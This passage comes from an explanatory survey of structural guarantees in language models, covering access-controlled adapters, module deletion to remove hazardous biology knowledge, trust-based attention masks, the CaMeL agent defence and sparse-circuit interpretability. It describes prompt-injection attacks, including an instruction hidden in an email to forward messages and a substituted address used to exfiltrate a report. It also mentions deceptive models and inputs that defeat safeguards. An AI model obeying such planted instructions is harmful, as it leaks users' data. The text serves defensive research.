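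To achieve it, Tiwari and colleagues start with a model trained on public data and freeze it. They then train a small add-on, called an adapter, on each domain separately. When a user sends a query, the system runs the few most relevant adapters that the user is allowed to use. With access to domains A and B but not C, the diagram looks like this, leaving out the public model:

```
              reply
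                |
   [          answer          ]          x
     |          |         |              |
     |      [train A] [train B]      [train C]
     |          |         |              |
   query     data A    data B         data C
```

The output of "train C" is discarded, so the usual deletions prove that C's data cannot influence the reply, as long as each adapter is trained only on data from its own domain.

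Tiwari and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2 with 50 Reddit forums as domains. Access to all 50 lowered perplexity by about 38% compared with the public model alone, and access to only one lowered it by 11.5% on average. Fine-tuning one ordinary model on all the forums together lowered it by 48% but did not keep the forums separate. Running three adapters in parallel on three GPUs added at most 1.9% to the response time.

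Selecting adapters requires as much care as training them, because a router trained on all the domains could reveal something about C through its choice between A and B. Tiwari and colleagues therefore designed three selection methods meant to use only the domains a user can access. As printed, however, one of them uses every domain when it groups similar domains into clusters beforehand to speed up the search. The system later finds the nearest cluster using only the accessible domains, but C may already have affected whether A and B share a cluster. If they do, the user may get both adapters, and if not, only one. C's data can therefore influence the reply, which violates the paper's own definition.

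The problem is easy to avoid. Another of the three methods compares the query directly with each accessible domain. It was somewhat more accurate and caused no noticeable delay with up to tens of thousands of domains. Still, the mistake shows why the diagram has to include the code that chooses the modules.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a much larger model. Each data owner receives a public model with 7 billion parameters and trains a new expert on its own data, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. The owner also trains the router row that scores the new expert. Combining the experts requires no joint training, and deleting an expert and its row is meant to guarantee that the owner's data no longer affects the model.

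With seven such experts, the average benchmark score rose from 42.4 to 52.4. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

The best version, however, includes an optional step that weakens the guarantee. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble its private data, and the developers use these documents to tune every row of the router together. If the news owner later withdraws, its private data still influences the remaining rows, though probably very little, because it affected which public documents were used to tune them. The version without this step has the stricter guarantee and scored 51.3, only about one point lower. A developer could also repeat the tuning without the documents that the withdrawn owner's classifier selected.

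A model may still be able to produce what a dataset contains after the dataset's influence is removed. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics data and checked whether any of ten continuations nearly matched the original. The model with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7% of the documents. A public model not trained on the data still reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings have a predictable continuation. Similarly, after a newspaper withdraws its articles, a model may still state the same facts if other websites reported them. The guarantee covers only the influence of the newspaper's copy, which may be all that its owner wants.

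### Deleting a module to remove a capability

A developer worried about biological weapons cares little about which document taught a model to make a pathogen more dangerous, and much more about whether the model can still explain how to do it. Several research groups therefore try to concentrate a model's knowledge of a whole subject in one module and then delete that module.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes the basic method. During training, the optimiser uses gradients to adjust each weight so as to reduce the model's error. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments depending on the type of data, so that, for example, biology texts can change only a designated part of the network.

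Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project by Anthropic and its research fellows, improve on this with a method called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They treated the articles in three ways:

- Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved parameters.
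- A tenth of the other articles passed through the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles could use and update everything.

After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

Reserving parameters for biology does not give the kind of guarantee that separate adapters provide, even if every label is correct. The biology articles change the reserved parameters, which are active while the model trains on the third group of articles. The biology articles therefore affect the model's errors on that group, and those errors affect the updates to the parameters that remain. An article about medicine or farming can also teach some biology, whatever its label.

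The experimental results are nevertheless good. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish parameters, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but the trend may not continue in models ten thousand times larger.

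Shilov and colleagues also found that the Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology to the level of an ordinary model. After RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal response to unwanted text, relearning took only 13 million. The new method slowed general learning by about 6% and gave the same resistance to relearning as removing biology and related subjects from the training data. Shilov and colleagues expect the model to remain vulnerable when someone puts the missing information in the prompt, because the model can still use information it is given there.

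*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds several small modules to each MLP block and ties each to a type of data. The operator, rather than a learned router, chooses which modules are permitted and switches off the rest, so no prompt can activate a forbidden module. One training run can serve different users, and the results approximate those of five separate models, each trained on filtered data.

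Those methods require training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues instead try to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts after a model has learned it. They add 8 experts to every layer and train only these experts and the router on hazardous text. On ordinary text, they switch the new experts off and train the original ones. They hope the original experts will gradually lose their hazardous knowledge because nothing reinforces it.

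Deleting the new experts can leave much of the hazardous knowledge in the model. Intern-S2, another open model, initially answered 83.4% of questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing would score 25%. It scored 79.4% after the move and still scored 64.3% after the new experts were deleted. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts instead left the score at 78.9%, so the new experts did hold some of the relevant knowledge. But most of the model's advantage over guessing remained in the attention layers, the shared experts and the other original experts. Jin and colleagues then applied RMU to some of the remaining experts, which lowered the score to 29.6%.

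After the whole procedure, Qwen3.5 scored 32.4% on the biology questions with the removable experts deleted and 80.8% with them restored. Deleting them lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by only 2.9 points. This is strong evidence that the experts had come to hold something the model needed for the biology questions. It doesn't prove that the remaining model lacks the knowledge, because a test score measures only what the model revealed in its answers.

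The removal also lasted better than other methods during further training on ordinary instructions. On Qwen3.5, the score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while a model treated with RMU alone went from 44.1% to 78.3%. On Intern-S2, however, the score with expert removal rose to 55.0%. In all these runs, Jin and colleagues kept the removable experts attached during the further training and deleted them afterwards, so the experts could absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise have gone elsewhere in the model. The finished public model lacks these experts, so it does not have this protection when someone downloads it and trains it further.

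### Attention masks based on trust

A developer can also separate parts of a model's input, rather than parts of the model itself. The aim is to counter prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Aayush Gupta, 2025) proposes giving each token a trust level based on its source and using the attention mask to block forbidden connections between tokens. The system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, might have a level of 100, the user's words 80 and a web page 20. A cryptographic signature prevents an attacker from changing these levels.

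The mask works by the same mathematics as a causal mask, so it could provide a real structural guarantee. Gupta's theorem states that a token with lower trust can never influence the final vector at a position with higher trust. But the mask printed in the August 2025 preprint points the wrong way. It blocks position i from reading position j when Tᵢ < Tⱼ, where T is the trust level. The theorem needs it to block the connection when Tᵢ > Tⱼ:

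| Connection | Printed mask | What the theorem needs |
|---|---|---|
| User's words read the web page | Allowed | Blocked |
| Web page reads the user's words | Blocked | Allowed |

With the mask as printed, the theorem fails when a web page comes before a user's question. The positions in the question have higher trust, so the mask lets them attend to the page, and the page can influence their vectors in the first layer. The proof wrongly assumes that the mask gives these connections a weight of zero.

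The mask as printed would suit another of Gupta's goals, keeping trusted secrets out of less trusted outputs. A developer who wanted both guarantees would need both masks. Each source could then read only text at its own trust level, so the model could not apply the system prompt to the user's question.

Gupta reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded against the protected model, while about half succeeded without protection. The software may apply the mask in the right direction, but this result can't establish that. Even if the tests represent real attacks well, 346 failed attacks show only that the success rate is probably below about 0.9%.

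Reversing the mask would repair the theorem but would not solve the practical problem. Suppose the system prompt comes first, then the user's request to summarise a web page, then the page itself. The causal mask already stops the page from influencing the earlier text, so the trust mask adds no protection there. If the reply's tokens count as trusted, the corrected mask stops them from attending to the page, so the model cannot summarise it. Gupta instead gives generated tokens the lowest trust level in the text that precedes them, which puts the reply at the same level as the page. The model can then summarise the page, but the theorem no longer rules out the page's influence on the reply.

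A better mask cannot remove this conflict. If the page had no influence on the reply, the model would give the same summary for every page. The user wants the page to affect the summary, but not to make the assistant send an email or delete a file. A useful guarantee therefore must distinguish the words the system produces from the actions it takes.

### Keeping untrusted text out of an agent's plan

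CaMeL, a 2025 system for AI agents that use tools, divides work between two language models, as described in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model extracts information from the untrusted data but cannot use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and passes values between its steps.

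Suppose a user asks the agent to find the date of a meeting in Bob's last email and put it in the calendar. The plan might be:

```
email = last_email(sender="Bob")
date  = extract(email, "date of the meeting")
add_to_calendar("Meeting with Bob", date)
```

An attacker who hides "forward every message to this address" in the email may completely fool the quarantined model. That model still cannot add a line to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the email and never receives the email's contents. The email has no path to the program, so the discard proof applies when each language model is treated as a single box.

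The attacker can still change the date, since it has to come from the email. That may be a minor problem in a calendar, but the same weakness is serious if the user asks the agent to send a confidential report to the address in Bob's email. The attacker could substitute their own address and receive the report without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy and allows or refuses the action. A policy could refuse to send the report to anyone not on the report's list of permitted readers, whatever address the quarantined model extracts.

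This second protection depends on how good the policy is. If the rule allows the agent to send files to any address found in an email, the attack works. If it forbids all such addresses, the agent can't help a user who wants to reply to a new customer. Someone has to decide which flows of information are legitimate, because a diagram doesn't show this.

Some requests also let untrusted text affect what the agent does. If the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue, an attacker who changes the due date can trigger the payment, but cannot trigger an action that the plan omits. If the user writes "do whatever Bob asks in his email", the privileged model cannot write a complete plan without the email's contents. Letting it read the email would allow more flexible behaviour, but would also let untrusted text influence the plan, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

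Evaluations on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on everyday tasks while attackers try to mislead them, suggest that the loss of usefulness is acceptable for many requests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, found CaMeL much more secure than defences that restrict an agent's tools or mark and surround untrusted text in the prompt, with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks and performed tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. The few successful attacks need not contradict the guarantee about plans, because an attacker may succeed by changing a value without changing the plan.

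CaMeL protects against hostile text, but not against a privileged model that writes a harmful plan without being influenced by such text. The policy may stop some of the plan's actions, but separating the two models does not help.

### What an auditor needs to understand

An auditor could check that Bob's email cannot change the plan without seeing inside either language model. The same is true of the separately trained adapters, when the system selects them directly from the accessible domains, and of a trust mask that blocks influence in the right direction. In each case, the auditor has to check the data labels and the code that connects the modules, which is far less work than interpreting billions of weights. The log of a mixture-of-experts model also needs no interpretation, but it covers only past conversations.

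Modules whose contents have not been inspected are much less useful to a developer who wants to show that a model no longer knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A deleted module cannot influence the output, but the developer must also show that the remaining modules lack this knowledge, and the auditor has not looked inside them.

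## Whether sparse weights restore no-influence claims

Checking what information the remaining modules contain would be easier in a network whose internals people can understand. OpenAI researchers have tried to train one by forcing most of its weights to be exactly zero. A zero weight transmits nothing, so it is equivalent to a missing connection. With enough connections removed, the network might support no-influence claims about its internal components that a dense transformer cannot.

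### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues train small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they keep only the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the others to zero. The network starts dense, and they gradually reduce the number of nonzero weights over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Making a model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

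To test whether such models are easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The search could switch off individual neurons, individual channels (single numbers inside an attention head), and individual points where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. It froze everything it switched off at its average value, a form of ablation that cannot by itself establish how the full model works.

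The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Performance on a task dropped severely when only its circuit was ablated, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the size difference on three tasks in English, though on one task only some sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model.

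### How a sparse model closes a string

Suppose the model is reading the code `print("hello`. The string opened with a double quote, so it has to close with one too. The circuit for this task works as follows, from bottom to top:

```
            closing quote
                  |
   [ copy the value from wherever ]
   [ the key is high              ]
        |                   |
       key                value
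        |                   |
   [ opening   ]     [ double: positive ]
   [ quote?    ]     [ single: negative ]
        |                   |
        +---------*---------+
                  |
            opening quote
```

Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it marks where the string began. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A head in a later layer attends most to the earlier positions whose keys best match the query at the current position. The query is almost constant and the key comes from the first neuron, so the head attends to the opening quote. It copies the second neuron's value to the current position, where a positive value favours a double quote and a negative value a single one.

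The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. They are confident that the mechanism is correct for the strings in their task.

Suppose an auditor wants to prove that the function name before the bracket can never affect which quote closes the string. The circuit contains no route from the name to the answer, but it is only a small part of the model. The circuit's four main components (the two neurons, the key channel and the value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of these, so a claim about all inputs has to account for the other 32.

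Some of those edges carry information into the four components, so unfamiliar text could change what the neurons compute. Others carry information out, and these don't matter to this claim but would if the auditor wanted to show that the type of quote affects nothing else. The auditor would also have to check every route to the answer that avoids the four components. Freezing the rest of the network left performance on the task almost intact, but this supports only observed no-influence for strings like those in the task.

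The other two circuits are harder to isolate:

| Task | Main components | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6, plus 59 left out of the description | 283, plus 1,217 |

Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the string circuit from its edges alone, without examples of the task, but they expect this to be difficult for the other two circuits.

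### Missing edges and missing paths

Removing most of the edges may still leave a path between two components, because a few edges per component are enough to create an enormous number of paths. If each component feeds three others, one component can reach 3 others in one step, 9 in two steps and

3⁹ = 19,683

in nine steps, which is more than enough to cover a layer with 10,000 components. Some of these paths lead to the same place, so the real number is smaller. If the connections are random, nine steps reach about 72% of the layer, and more steps eventually reach about 94%. The remaining 6% consists mostly of components that happen to have no incoming connection at all.

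A transformer has plenty of steps, at least 32 in an eight-layer model, because each attention or MLP block multiplies by at least two weight matrices in succession. The residual stream also preserves anything that has already arrived. Real connections are not random, and a trained network could in principle separate into parts that never interact. But training works against extreme isolation, because Gao and colleagues avoid leaving any neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights. They do this to prevent neurons from becoming permanently inactive, and acknowledge that it may keep some irrelevant ones active.

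The design also connects components in ways that do not appear among the weights, for example through normalisation. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the average, so a channel that holds zero stays at zero, which is desirable in a sparse model. But RMSNorm still divides each channel by the root mean square of all the channels, so it couples components just as it does in a dense transformer.

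Drori found that switching off most of a network shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation magnifies whatever remains. A small circuit can then give a confident answer that it would not have given at the original scale. When Drori held the scale at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

The sparse models also limit how many values can be active. At many points they keep only the quarter of the values that are furthest from zero and set the rest to zero. Suppose a block has eight neurons and keeps two of them:

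| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neurons 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 or less |
| After selection | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Before selection, with neuron 3 raised | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 or less |
| After selection | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Raising neuron 3 turned off neuron 2, although no weight connects them. In an ordinary transformer, neurons in the same MLP block can't affect one another at the same position. The selection step therefore creates influences that a dense model lacks.

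Finally, the models contain one dense part, a table with a number for every pair of tokens, which comes to about 4.2 million entries for a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. The entries for the most recent token go straight into the logits, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which. The table is easy to read, but it gives the most recent token a direct path to the logit of every possible next token.

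So the full diagram, taken strictly, rules out almost no influence between working components that the order of computation doesn't already rule out. The causal mask's guarantees about positions still hold, because selection, like normalisation, treats each position separately.

A designer could remove the extra connections by dividing by a fixed number instead of the stream's length, and by using a fixed threshold instead of choosing the largest values. An ordinary graph search could then identify any paths that the zero weights had removed. But such a model might be harder to train, and its exclusions would be known only after training. Further training could make a zero weight nonzero again, since the method adjusts every weight before deciding which ones to keep. A developer would have to freeze the pattern of zeros to make the exclusions permanent.

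Exact zeros are useful even without missing paths. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains that they are a straightforward way to be sure a model has no "interference weights", which are small unwanted connections between unrelated features. In a dense model, a proof from the weights that one feature doesn't affect another has to bound a huge number of these small effects. In a sparse model most of them are exactly absent, so a proof of functional no-influence has fewer terms to bound.

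### Predicting a failure from a circuit

The bracket-counting circuit is the best evidence that Gao and colleagues understood something real about their models. The model's task is to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list.

A channel in one head marks every opening bracket. The head attends about equally to all earlier tokens, so its output is roughly the share of them that are opening brackets. A second head favours two closing brackets when this share is high enough.

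An average is a poor way to count brackets because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose the model closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15, and otherwise closes one. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the same two brackets are among 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. The model can also close too many. A flat list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, but adding a two-token comment before it that contains another opening bracket raises the average to about 0.17, so the model closes two.

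Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of mistake from the circuit and then produced them in the model. An unmatched bracket in a comment made the model close a flat list twice, and a very long nested list made it close only once. The second attack worked on the full model, not just the extracted circuit, and the error closely followed the size of the channel that stores the average. The same attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they may count in a similar way.

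This correct prediction is stronger evidence than a good ablation score, because it concerned a new kind of input and could easily have been wrong. A safety team could use the same approach to find inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. But an explanation that predicts some failures does not rule out others. To show that comments never affect how the model closes a list, a developer would have to change the mechanism and then prove that comments could not affect list closing in any other way.

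### Understanding one weight at a time

A circuit describes what some weights do for one task, but those weights may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore examine single weights across a sample of ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, find the places where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places, such as "the current token is a number".

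They test each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies. This must undo at least 75% of the damage. Restoring it everywhere else must undo no more than 25%, and the rule may cover at most half of the text. On passages that had played no part in writing the rules, these were the shares of sampled nonzero weights that reliably passed:

| Model | Share of weights |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15% |
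| Drori's sparse model of short stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The rates depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, differing by up to about 30 percentage points in a less strict version of the test. But the ranking of the four models stayed the same, so the advantage of sparse weights seems real.

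In the string-closing circuit, for example, one weight discourages the model from closing an open string too early. A rule that used only the current token failed, scoring −0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a rule that looked back eight tokens scored 0.83. The circuit's explanation covers only which quote closes the string, so an auditor who relied on the circuit alone could miss the weight's effect on when the string closes.

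A weight can still have effects elsewhere when its rule passes. Up to a quarter of the measured effect can come from places the rule doesn't cover, and more may appear on text from a different source, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test. They also stress that the rules identify when a weight matters, not what it computes.

Sparse activity can make a network easier to read without removing any connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP block but only 8 allowed to be active for each token. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could predict whether it would be active with about 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss. Across 15 further prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a prediction. Yet the weights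 are dense, so every neuron can receive input from every channel of the residual stream, and choosing the 8 active neurons requires comparing all 8,192. Like a log of active experts, the short list of active neurons makes the model easier to read, but it doesn't show that any path of influence is missing.

### Transferring the structure to dense models

Since developers already have capable dense models, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They train the sparse model together with bridges, which translate the dense model's internal values into the sparse model's and back before every block. The training rewards accurate translation. It also includes hybrid runs, in which one model processes the first part of the network, a bridge translates the result, and the other model finishes. The training rewards these runs when the final prediction matches the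 dense model's.

They tested this on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they changed a channel that represents the type of quote so that a double quote looked like a single one. Translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test with a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon also worked, but less strongly.

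These are two hand-picked examples, and Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary. The training also covers only hybrids that switch between the models once, although the eight blocks of a four-layer model allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations of sparse and dense blocks. More importantly for a no-influence claim, both tests show that a feature does affect the output. Concluding that a path missing from the sparse model is also missing from the dense model would require a bound on the worst-case difference between them, but the training reduces only the average difference.

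Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model from scratch. They replace each dense weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, that consist largely of zeros:

W ≈ AB.

The numbers between A and B become the new components, each with far fewer connections than in a dense factorisation. This worked for a single matrix in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. In GPT-2 small, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 matrices in the attention and MLP blocks, which left 26.8 million nonzero weights. The loss was 3.90 at first and fell to 3.44 after they retrained the nonzero weights with the zeros fixed. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but used about 140 times as much text.

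The method takes impressively little compute, but both of those models had only about 68% zeros, so the comparison is weak evidence about networks as sparse as OpenAI's. Two sparse matrices can also produce a dense product. Suppose 768 components lie between A and B, and a quarter of the entries in each matrix are nonzero, scattered at random. Each input then connects to each output through an average of 768 × ¼ × ¼ = 48 components, so almost every pair has a path. The replacement is also approximate, and it leaves the original normalisation in place.

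Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse training to produce frontier models. It needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense training for comparable ability, and they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. DeepSeek-V3 uses roughly a thousand times that many weights per token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still describes this limit as a challenge.

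Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained sparse versions of a transformer with 416 million parameters, but only on short artificial proofs and with at most 90% of the weights set to zero. Even at 90%, each neuron still takes input from about 205 of the residual stream's 2,048 channels. If those connections are spread evenly, a neuron in one MLP block can reach almost every neuron in the next within two steps.

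Gao and colleagues propose two more modest uses. One is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, in the hope that frontier models contain similar circuits. The other is to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of texts that involve, for example, deception or refusals, which they think could be valuable for safety cases. This would take much less work than explaining everything a frontier model does. It might reveal a mechanism that developers could then monitor or try to remove, but the sparse model would have been trained to match the dense one only on the chosen texts. If the dense model deceived people by a different mechanism in other situations, the sparse model might not contain that mechanism.

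## What ablation experiments on extracted circuits show

Researchers were extracting circuits from dense models before OpenAI trained sparse ones for that purpose. The best-studied circuit comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once, and GPT-2 small prefers it to "John" 99.3% of the time. Sutter and colleagues later gave the same kind of task to untrained models.

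The experiment has four steps:

1. **Choose a task and a score.** Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the gap between the logits of the two names.
2. **Select the components.** Working backwards from the logits, they picked out 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.
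3. **Ablate the other heads.** They replaced each one's activation with its average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This average still carries the information that a name should come next, but not which name.
4. **Compare the outputs.** The circuit kept 87% of the full model's average gap.

Wang and colleagues left every MLP block in GPT-2 small running, so their experiment doesn't show, even for that model, that the components outside the circuit never matter to the answer. In early tests, they could knock out any single MLP block except the first and the model still did the task well. When they knocked out all 11 blocks after the first, it could no longer do the task, so it needs at least some of them.

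### A sufficient circuit in a six-part network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0.

XOR returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. Because v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output always equals x₂:

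| x₁ | x₂ | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ | Full model | Without v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

If an experimenter keeps v₁ and sets every other component to zero, the output is still x₂ on all four inputs, so v₁ is a perfect circuit. But v₂ and v₄ together are also a perfect circuit, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂, and they don't include v₁. In total, 16 of the 64 possible sets of components reproduce the model exactly.

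v₂ still matters in the full model, however. Removing only v₂ makes the answer wrong whenever x₁ = 1, because nothing then cancels v₃. The test that found v₁ did not reveal this because it removed v₂ and v₃ together. It showed that one can remove all the other components at once, but not that one can remove only some of them.

More tests of the same kind don't help. Removing v₁ and keeping the rest always gives an output of 0, so v₁ also gets an ideal completeness score. Replacing v₂ to v₆ with their values from a run on another input leaves the output unchanged, just as setting them to zero does, because the five always combine to 0.

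Removing a circuit's components one at a time can also make unnecessary components look necessary. In the circuit made of v₁, v₂ and v₃, removing any one component produces wrong answers, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works perfectly alone.

### From the prompts tested to all prompts

The XOR network has only four possible inputs, so an experimenter can test them all. A language model has too many to test, so the experimenter has to use a sample. If a circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 10,000 independent prompts, the experimenter can be 95% confident, by the same formula as for safety tests, that the two disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts. This bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the sample.

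That condition is hard to meet when the prompts come from templates. If all 10,000 sentences use the same 15 templates, they test many names and objects but only 15 wordings. Solving (1 − q)¹⁵ = 0.05 gives q ≈ 0.18. So even if the templates were a random sample of all the ways to pose the task, the circuit could fail on up to about 18% of the others. Researchers write their templates by hand, so even this weaker bound may not hold.

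Hadad and colleagues used a verification program to test whether circuits that matched small image-recognition networks on sampled images also stayed close enough to them on every slightly altered version of those images. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits did, depending on the dataset. The program can also guide a search for circuits that pass this test, but this takes far longer.

Published circuits for language models rarely match the full model perfectly, and averaging across prompts can hide the mismatch. Suppose the full model has a gap of 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit has a gap of 8 on one and 0 on the other. Both average 4, so the circuit scores 100% without matching the model on either prompt. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the GPT-2 circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual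 prompts. A few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's own gap was close to zero.

### Components that compensate

Wang and colleagues also found "backup" heads, which copy the right name to the output only when the experimenter ablates the regular name movers. A simplified example shows why this makes ablation results hard to interpret. Suppose head A normally adds 3 to the right name's logit, and head B adds whatever A falls short of 3:

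| | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B ablated | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the two heads one at a time will show no effect, although the model cannot favour the right name without at least one of them.

Later researchers called this self-repair and found it in more than one task. In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind team ablated whole attention layers and saw other layers compensate. Dropout trains a network to cope with missing parts, but the compensation occurred even in models trained without it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text from the training data instead of a special task.

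"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured self-repair by comparing what an attention head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for about 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and the logit rose when the head was ablated.

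Some of this compensation comes from the final normalisation, which magnifies whatever remains after an ablation, as it did in Drori's sparse circuits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of the repair. In the GPT-2 name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes another 39% of the repair to two heads that normally push down the logit of the name the model is about to give. When the name movers are ablated, these heads push less. (The two percentages come from different experiments, so one can't add them.)

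More recent evidence suggests that layers also counteract each other without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between successive layers' contributions was about −0.2 across much of the network. If both contributions have the same length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

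Ablating a layer also changes what the next layer does, so the measured effect reflects both layers. GPT-2 was one of the two model families without the pattern. Much of what researchers know about circuits comes from GPT-2 small, which may be unusually easy to analyze.

### The choice of replacement value

An ablation result also depends on what the experimenter replaces the original activation with. Miller and colleagues retested the GPT-2 circuit with several reasonable variations. They replaced activations with averages or with values from another prompt, at every token or only at some, and for whole components or only for particular connections between them. The original score was 87%, but some versions scored above 100% and others below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' own description of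 the circuit had a median well above 100%.

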